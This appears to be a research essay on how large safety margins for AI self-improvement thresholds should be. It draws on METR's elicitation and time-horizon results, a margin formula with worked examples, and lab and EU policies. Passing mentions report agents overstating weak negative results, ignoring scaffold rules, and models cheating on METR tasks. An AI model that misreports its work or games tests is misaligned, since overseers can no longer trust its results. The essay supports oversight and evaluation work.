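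If METR is right, agents with high benchmark scores are speeding up AI development. But METR measured that speed mostly by how fast new models improve on tasks with clear answers, so scores might be improving faster than the models' ability to do research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which makes METR's conclusion difficult for others to check.

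### Open research questions

In many tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a number, such as the time needed to train a small language model. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks, including training models at the level of GPT-2. Open-ended research also involves choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed.

Some AI developers have tested this by sending AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. In 2025, a workshop accepted one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist. But acceptance is a noisy measure. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

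Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, GPU credits and full web access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

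They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed research directions close to those of the original authors. But they tested these directions on small or artificial datasets, dismissed them, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. In both runs, the agent gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

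This is the clearest example of a gap between engineering and research, because the same agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research within a single project. A scaffold that improved their engineering would not have changed the outcome. Still, there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They included collaborators who don't all share their views, and released most of the material so that others could judge it.

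### Whether elicitation matters more on open-ended work

Some of the agents' mistakes look easy to correct. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the model-access budget unspent. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be. A scaffold could enforce these rules. On PaperBench, preventing o1 from stopping early nearly doubled its score. An agent has many more chances to make such mistakes in a six-day project than in a bug fix, so a better scaffold might improve performance more on open-ended research than on short coding tasks, where scaffold gains have often been small.

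But forcing an agent to use its whole budget would help only if the agent used it well. These agents requested dozens of reviews from other AI systems, and none recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the problems human experts later raised, but the agents only added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. Another three days of working this way would probably not have produced a good paper.

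Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and money for model access, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw was the main cause of the failures, but it doesn't rule out a large gain from a scaffold built for research, since Codex is a coding product. They plan to test better scaffolds.

How much such a scaffold could achieve depends on why the agents failed, and the researchers disagree about that. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they settled on a conclusion early and could no longer make good use of feedback. If they settled too early, there might be a simple remedy, such as giving the data to a copy of the model that has not seen the earlier reasoning. If they lacked creativity, the problem is closer to what METR calls a real failure, and a new scaffold would probably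 help less.

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 suggest that a strong enough model may be able to do hard intellectual work with little elicitation, without an elaborate scaffold. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them. It withdrew three of the resulting manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

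However, that success rate is only about 9%, so better elicitation had plenty of room to raise it. Mathematics also suits the model better than most AI research does, because someone has already stated the problem precisely and a computer can often check the proof, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly at choosing what to test and judging whether the result meant anything.

The mathematical model was also unreleased, so outsiders could not test whether a better scaffold would have solved more of the problems. Similarly, in automated AI research, a developer's staff may be using a model that no outside evaluator has examined, and scaffold gains measured on released models may overstate or understate the gains for that model. To find out, the developer would have to compare scaffolds on that same model, using research questions with no public answers, and have experts grade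 the results.

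## How large the margin should be: units, a worked calculation and existing rules

Evaluators have stated safety margins in percentage points on a test, multiples of the time horizon or of effective compute, and months of progress. A margin that looks large in one of these units can be small in another.

### Why percentage points mislead

Percentage points are the easiest unit, because most tests report a success rate. But the same number of points can represent very different improvements. METR's better scaffolds raised GPT-4 from 30% to 38% on its tasks, and switching from MLAB to AIDE raised GPT-4o from 0.8% to 8.7% on MLE-bench. Both gains are about 8 points, but GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter more often, while GPT-4o succeeded about eleven times as often.

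Percentage points are also misleading near 100%. An agent that improves from 91% to 99% gains only eight points but fails one-ninth as often. If a model already scores 99.4% on a test, a ten-point margin is meaningless because the score can't exceed 100%.

A better scale uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds:

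log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

METR fits its time-horizon curves on a log-odds scale, where a success rate of 50% is 0, 38% is −0.49 and 30% is −0.85. METR assumes that a model's log-odds fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles. An assessor who knows that amount can convert a change in score into a factor on the time horizon.

The calculations below assume that the log-odds fall by 0.7 per doubling. This agrees with a rule of thumb in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR expected the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time to be about a quarter of its 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is two steps of about 0.7, and halving the task length twice gives a quarter. The factor on the horizon is then

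factor = 2^(change in log-odds / 0.7)

The factor also converts into months of progress if horizons double every four months, as in the faster of METR's two trends. The table shows both conversions for four gains of 8 points.

| Rise in score | Change in log-odds | Factor on time horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 9% | 2.28 | 9.6 | 13 |
| 30% to 38% | 0.36 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 46% to 54% | 0.32 | 1.4 | 2 |
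| 91% to 99% | 2.28 | 9.6 | 13 |

A fixed margin of 8 points would therefore cover about two months of progress in the middle of the scale and more than a year at either end. The large factors at the ends are also the least reliable, because they depend on a few tasks. On a test with 100 tasks, one lucky success can raise the score from 1% to 2%, which would double the horizon by this formula.

### Horizons, compute and months

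Expressing the margin as a factor on the time horizon lets the assessor state the threshold in the same unit, as a length of task. But the factor applies only to the kind of task tested. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an assessor can't compare a horizon on software tasks with a threshold set for the task of choosing experiments.

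Effective compute is a convenient unit for decisions about the next training run, because a developer knows how much compute it plans to use. It is less convenient for enhancements, because their compute-equivalent gains vary with the task and the size of the model.

Months of progress are the easiest unit to compare with the time until the next test or the time a developer needs to improve its security. But how much capability gain a month represents depends on how fast the field is moving.

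The next table converts between the units. It uses the same assumptions as before and Redwood Research's estimate that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

| Factor on horizon | Months of progress | Factor in effective compute | A score of 5% becomes | A score of 30% becomes | A score of 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 10% | 46% | 95% |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 18% | 63% | 97% |
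| 8 | 12 | 15 | 30% | 78% | 99% |

On these assumptions, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy equaled about eight months of progress, or a fourfold increase in the horizon. Under Anthropic's later estimate of 35-fold yearly growth, it equaled only about six months.

### METR's GPT-4 experiment as a factor

METR's experiment with GPT-4 gives a starting point for the size of the factors. The 46% in the table is near the top of METR's error bars for its best agent.

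| Change | Scores | Factor on horizon | Months at a four-month doubling | Months at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffold work | 30% to 38% | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, near the top of the uncertainty | 30% to 46% | 2.0 | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's post-training | 5% to 30% | 8.0 | 12 | 21 |

These factors depend on the assumed slope of 0.7. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.4 rather than 4, which implies a slope of about 0.57. With that slope, the three factors become 1.5, 2.3 and 13, so the smaller two change little and the largest grows by more than half.

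A more serious problem is that the formula treats all the tasks as equally long. METR's tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a better agent gains little on tasks it already passes or tasks far beyond its ability. An overall gain of 8 points therefore requires a larger improvement than the formula gives. METR's 2024 scoring method, which has seven levels of task length, allows a rough check. If the success rate rose by an average of 8 points across those levels, the total would rise by 0.56 of a level, which multiplies the score in hours by about 2.2. Even if the 8 points are accurate, the scaffold work may therefore have been worth a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2.

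An assessor can avoid this conversion by measuring the time horizon directly with both scaffolds, as METR did for Claude Code and Codex. The conversion is useful mainly for older results, where only the success rates are available.

### A rule for the margin

Test-day shortfall, later gains and errors in the estimates each multiply the horizon, so an assessor can combine them in one rule. Flag the model if

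H × S × G × U ≥ T

where

- **H** is the measured time horizon, on tasks like those the threshold concerns;
- **S** is the expected test-day shortfall, as a factor (1 if the testers missed nothing);
- **G** is the expected gain from new methods before the next test;
- **U** is an allowance for uncertainty in H, S and G;
- **T** is the threshold, as a length of task.

The margin is S × G × U. Because factors multiply, their logarithms add. Using logarithms to base 2, the assessor can count everything in doublings:

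log₂H + log₂S + log₂G + log₂U ≥ log₂T

A shortfall of half a doubling and a later gain of half a doubling make one doubling, or a factor of 2.

It would be too cautious to set U by adding up the worst case for each factor, since all the estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the largest plausible amount. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped when counted in doublings, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

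log₂U = √(a² + b² + c²)

Here a, b and c are the distances, in doublings, from the expected values of H, S and G to their high values. If the errors tend to occur together, U has to be larger than this.

### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative and is not any evaluator's official method. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 10 hours and the threshold is 40 hours on the same kind of task, so the model is two doublings below the threshold. The developer keeps the weights secure and will test the model again in six months.

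For the shortfall, the assessor uses METR's scaffold result, a factor of 1.4 with a high value of 2. For later gains, the assessor starts from Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training enhancements triple effective compute each year. That equals about five months of progress a year, which multiplies the horizon by 1.5 over six months. For the high value, the assessor uses the tenfold yearly rate that Lifland and colleagues calculated, which multiplies the horizon by 2.4 over six months.

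The measured horizon is uncertain as well. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. If the same holds here, the distances are 1.11 doublings for the horizon, 0.47 for the shortfall and 0.67 for later gains:

log₂U = √(1.11² + 0.47² + 0.67²) ≈ 1.38

U is therefore about 2.6. Without U, the model's projected horizon is 10 × 1.4 × 1.5, or about 22 hours using unrounded factors, and the model passes. With U, the projected horizon is about 57 hours and the assessor flags the model. The total margin is a factor of about 5.7, and more than half of it, counted in doublings, comes from uncertainty. On these assumptions, the model has only about a one in ten chance of reaching 40 hours within six months, but it is flagged because the rule uses the upper end of a 95% interval.

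The time until the next test changes the result.

| Months until the next test | Later gain (G) | Uncertainty (U) | Total margin | Longest measured horizon that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 11.3 hours |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 9.5 hours |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 hours |
| 12 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 hours |

The 10-hour model would pass only with monthly tests. Shortening the time between tests from a year to six months halves the margin, but shortening it from three months to one reduces it much less, because most of the remaining margin covers the measurement error and the shortfall. To reduce those, the assessor needs more tasks and better elicitation.

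The interval in the table should also include the time it takes to run the test and act on the result. METR's process takes at least one to two weeks. If stronger security would take three months to put in place, a developer that tests every three months needs the six-month margin.

Other assumptions matter less than might be expected, and a 10-hour model still fails in each of these cases. If horizons double every seven months instead of four, the six-month margin falls from 5.7 to 4.4. With a slope of 0.57 instead of 0.7, it rises to 6.3. Halving the measurement error would reduce the margin to 4.3, and the model would fail only narrowly.

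A surprising new method could produce a larger gain than this margin allows for. Reasoning training improved performance about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would, which is a nearly 6-fold increase in the horizon by the same conversion. A gain that large would raise the model's horizon to more than 80 hours before any allowance for uncertainty.

If the developer planned to publish the weights, G would have to include further training. On the same conversion, DeepSWE's training corresponds to a factor of 2.4, and AceGRPO's gain on Kaggle competitions to 2.8. The improvement of the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which started from a higher score, corresponds to only 1.3. These figures are rough because nobody has measured how the log-odds change with task length on those tests. With a gain like AceGRPO's, the 10-hour model would reach 40 hours even without an allowance for uncertainty.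 For a base model that nobody has yet trained as an agent, METR's factor of 8 is more relevant.

The rule also shows when a measurement is too imprecise to use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limit of METR's interval was 3.5 times the estimate when METR counted cheating runs as failures, and about 160 times the estimate when it discarded them. No sensible threshold leaves room for a factor of 160, so the assessor has to rely on other evidence.

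### How METR projected further development

METR's 2025 reports on OpenAI's models considered how capable the company's next models might become, as well as how much better elicitation might improve one model. METR reasoned that automated AI research could cause harm inside a company before a model is released. For GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to create this danger. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR updated that assessment to cover the following six months.

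The projection had three steps:

1. METR redrew its data at random many times. Each sample gave an estimate of the model's horizon and of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown.
2. In each sample, it moved the model's date back by 60 days, since OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release, and extended the growth from there.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the samples.

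This gave the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. Over the about seven months from the shifted start date to April, METR's two trends would multiply the horizon by 2 or by 3.4, so the rest of the factor of five comes from using a high percentile.

METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below a horizon of 20 hours, which is 7.4 times the measured horizon, and it still judged that level low-risk. The projected agents would fail more than half the time at tasks such as setting up a system that runs language models and keeps working through hardware failures, and more than a fifth of the time at day-long research tasks.

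METR tested whether the starting point was too low, which gives an estimate of the shortfall. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, a factor of 1.3. If the two effects multiplied, the horizon would be about 4 hours 55 minutes, still inside METR's original 95% interval.

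METR also estimated the longest horizon its tasks could measure. It imagined a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent's result on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The worst-case projection was therefore near the limit of what the tasks could measure.

METR warned that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months and that a breakthrough could break the trend. By March 2026, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was already above the worst case METR had projected for April. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't count as a failed forecast. But an assessor who had used it as an upper limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within four months.

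A projection like this already includes much of what is counted separately under the rule above, because each new model in the trend came with newer scaffolds and training methods. An assessor who also multiplies the projected horizon by a factor for later elicitation counts some of that progress twice.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin by name. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties of:

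- the sources of the risk, for example improvements in capability after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example under-elicitation or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- the safeguards, which someone might circumvent or switch off.

The first two items correspond closely to G, S and U in the rule. The code gives no number for any of them. A signatory must describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. For example, a developer could write that its conclusion depends on nobody finding a scaffold that more than doubles the model's horizon.

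A developer could make U less of a guess by keeping its old projections and checking how often later results exceeded them. If results exceeded the supposed 97.5th percentile in three projections out of ten, the allowance was too small.

The code also requires signatories to update the report when a model changes materially, such as through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a stronger one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model they have already assessed. The report must also describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. In the worked example, a six-month interval gives a margin of 5.7, but the code allows a different figure if the developer can justify it.

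The code covers automated research under "loss of control", which includes the risk of models autonomously creating or improving other AI systems. For most tests, it considers at least 20 business days appropriate. An assessor can compare this with METR's one or two weeks.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds

Developers' safety policies mostly define the threshold and leave the margin to judgment. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them used capability thresholds, and seven discussed how to elicit a model's full capabilities.

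Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One set of levels covers machine-learning research. The company tests for them with alert thresholds, which should warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An alert threshold is therefore a safety margin under the rule above, and it allows for the time between tests. But the framework gives no general figure for the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, so outsiders can't check whether the margin would cover a given improvement.

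Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, defines two levels of capability for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would have done in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be several months in which OpenAI produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

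OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical one even during development. The gap between the two levels works as a margin, because a developer that responds properly to the High level has some protections in place before a model reaches Critical. However, the factor of five is part of the Critical threshold itself, and OpenAI doesn't say how far below it a measured speed-up has to be.

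### Davidson's warning signs

Tom Davidson, the first author of the 2023 survey of enhancements, has proposed a threshold with a number for the warning. In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), he sets the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 12 months in that period, it would now halve every four months. He thinks this would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of research tasks.

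The company would pause development, unless it had strong protections, when it saw either of two signs:

- **Observed speed:** three years' worth of software progress happens in 18 months or less, and AI is a plausible cause. In the same example, the compute needed for training would fall eightfold in 18 months.
- **Test results:** AI can do enough research tasks by itself that it might soon triple the speed. Davidson suggests a set of ten tasks, chosen so that a model that can't do five of them could not plausibly cause a threefold speed-up.

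The company would repeat the measurement every two months, counting better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning as well as better training algorithms. The observed speed would therefore include the effect of elicitation, without a separate estimate.

A warning at twice the old pace leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger threshold of three times, and whether this is enough depends on how quickly progress accelerates. If the pace doubles every year, then by the time the average over the past 18 months reaches twice the old pace, the current pace is already about 3.2 times the old one, which is past the threshold. Davidson allows a shorter period, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. With that period, the warning comes when the current pace is about 2.4 times the old one, some four months before it reaches three times. Measuring only every two months could delay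 the warning by up to two of those four months.

Davidson includes the test because the observed-speed sign would fail in a sudden acceleration. The test needs its own allowance for elicitation. He asks the company to use the best possible scaffolds and tools, which reduces how far the test understates the model's abilities, but a model that completes four of the ten tasks might complete six with a scaffold invented a month later.

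The available measurements of speed are also too uncertain for a factor of 1.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range for METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up at 1.3 to 3. METR compared overall capability with an earlier period that began in March 2024 and did not isolate software, so its measure differs somewhat from Davidson's. Even so, the range extends from well below his warning level up to his danger threshold. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company could measure its own speed more often, but an outside check of that depth takes longer than the two months between Davidson's measurements.

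The table compares these approaches.

| Rule or proposal | Number for the threshold | Number for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | set by each developer | none |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | none for research in general terms | none |
| OpenAI's self-improvement category | five times the 2024 speed, as one sign of Critical | none |
| Davidson's proposal | three times the speed of software progress | warning at twice the speed, or at five of ten tasks |
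| METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | none, but a horizon of 20 hours is still too low | 97.5th percentile of a six-month projection |

Only Davidson and METR give figures that an outsider could use to repeat the judgment.

### Counting the same caution twice

A developer can be cautious when it sets the threshold, when it runs the test and when it adds the margin. If each step allows for the same uncertainty, the combined margin can be much larger than anyone intended.

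Suppose a developer thinks models become dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours. It sets an early-warning threshold of 40 hours, a factor of 4. Its testers count doubtful failures as successes, which raises the measured horizon by a factor of 1.5. It then applies the margin of 5.7 from the worked example. The three factors multiply to about 34, so the developer would flag a model whose true horizon was only 4.7 hours. If horizons double every four months, that is about 20 months before models reach 160 hours.

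Some of this may be justified. A threshold below the danger level can allow for uncertainty about what ability is dangerous, or for time to prepare safeguards, and S, G and U include neither. METR's review of Anthropic's August report depended on such a gap, because METR found the risk low even though it thought the models might have crossed the warning threshold. But if the developer chose 40 hours because scaffolds might improve, adding a factor for later scaffolds counts the same improvement twice.

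S should also be smaller if testers have already corrected spurious failures and run the model with a very large budget, because they have then removed part of the shortfall. METR's horizons may also be somewhat high. The people who set the human times came to each task with little background, and METR says this probably makes its estimates of human time too long. A measured 10-hour horizon may therefore correspond to less than 10 hours of work for a company's own experienced staff. If the developer defined its threshold in its own staff's hours, the measurement already includes some margin.

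S and G can also overlap. If an assessor estimates G from gains that came from scaffolds already available on the day of the test, then multiplies by S, the margin counts the same missed ability twice.

Stacking worst cases has a similar effect. In the worked example, adding the three distances directly instead of combining them gives 2.25 doublings, so U would be 4.8 instead of 2.6. Each high value was meant to leave roughly a 2.5% chance of a higher result, but together they would leave less than 0.1% if the errors are independent. That might be the right level of caution for a catastrophic risk, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

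A simple safeguard is for the developer to write down what each allowance covers and count each source of error in only one place. For example, the threshold might cover uncertainty about danger, S ability that the testers missed, G new methods, and U errors in the estimates.

### What a needlessly large margin costs

A false alarm about automated research could delay a product and also divert staff and chips from safety work that a company needs more to safeguards it doesn't need. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted its saved copies of the model and required an alignment test before internal use. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost".

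False alarms also weaken the rule. If an assessor flags every new model, the developer can't use the flags to decide which models need attention. Managers who have seen several harmless models fail the assessment are likely to ask for a higher threshold, and may get it just before a dangerous model arrives. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one, so Davidson allows an exception to some of his proposed limits in that case.

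These costs help determine how large U should be. Let F be the cost of flagging a model that would not have crossed the threshold, L the cost of missing one that would, and p the chance of crossing. Flagging is worth it if the expected loss from missing a crossing is larger than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × L > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + L)

Using the upper end of a 95% interval means flagging a model when p is above 2.5%, which makes sense if a missed crossing is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. In the worked example, p was about 10%, so flagging is worthwhile if a missed crossing is more than about nine times as bad. If it were only four times as bad, the developer should let the model pass, and U would be 1.5 instead of 2.6.

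The ratio depends on which precaution a flag triggers. Writing a risk report or running another month of tests is a small burden, so a developer can require a large margin before it skips those steps. Halting a training run for half a year is a much larger burden. A developer could therefore use the same estimates of S and G with several values of U, and start the lighter precautions well before the heavier ones.
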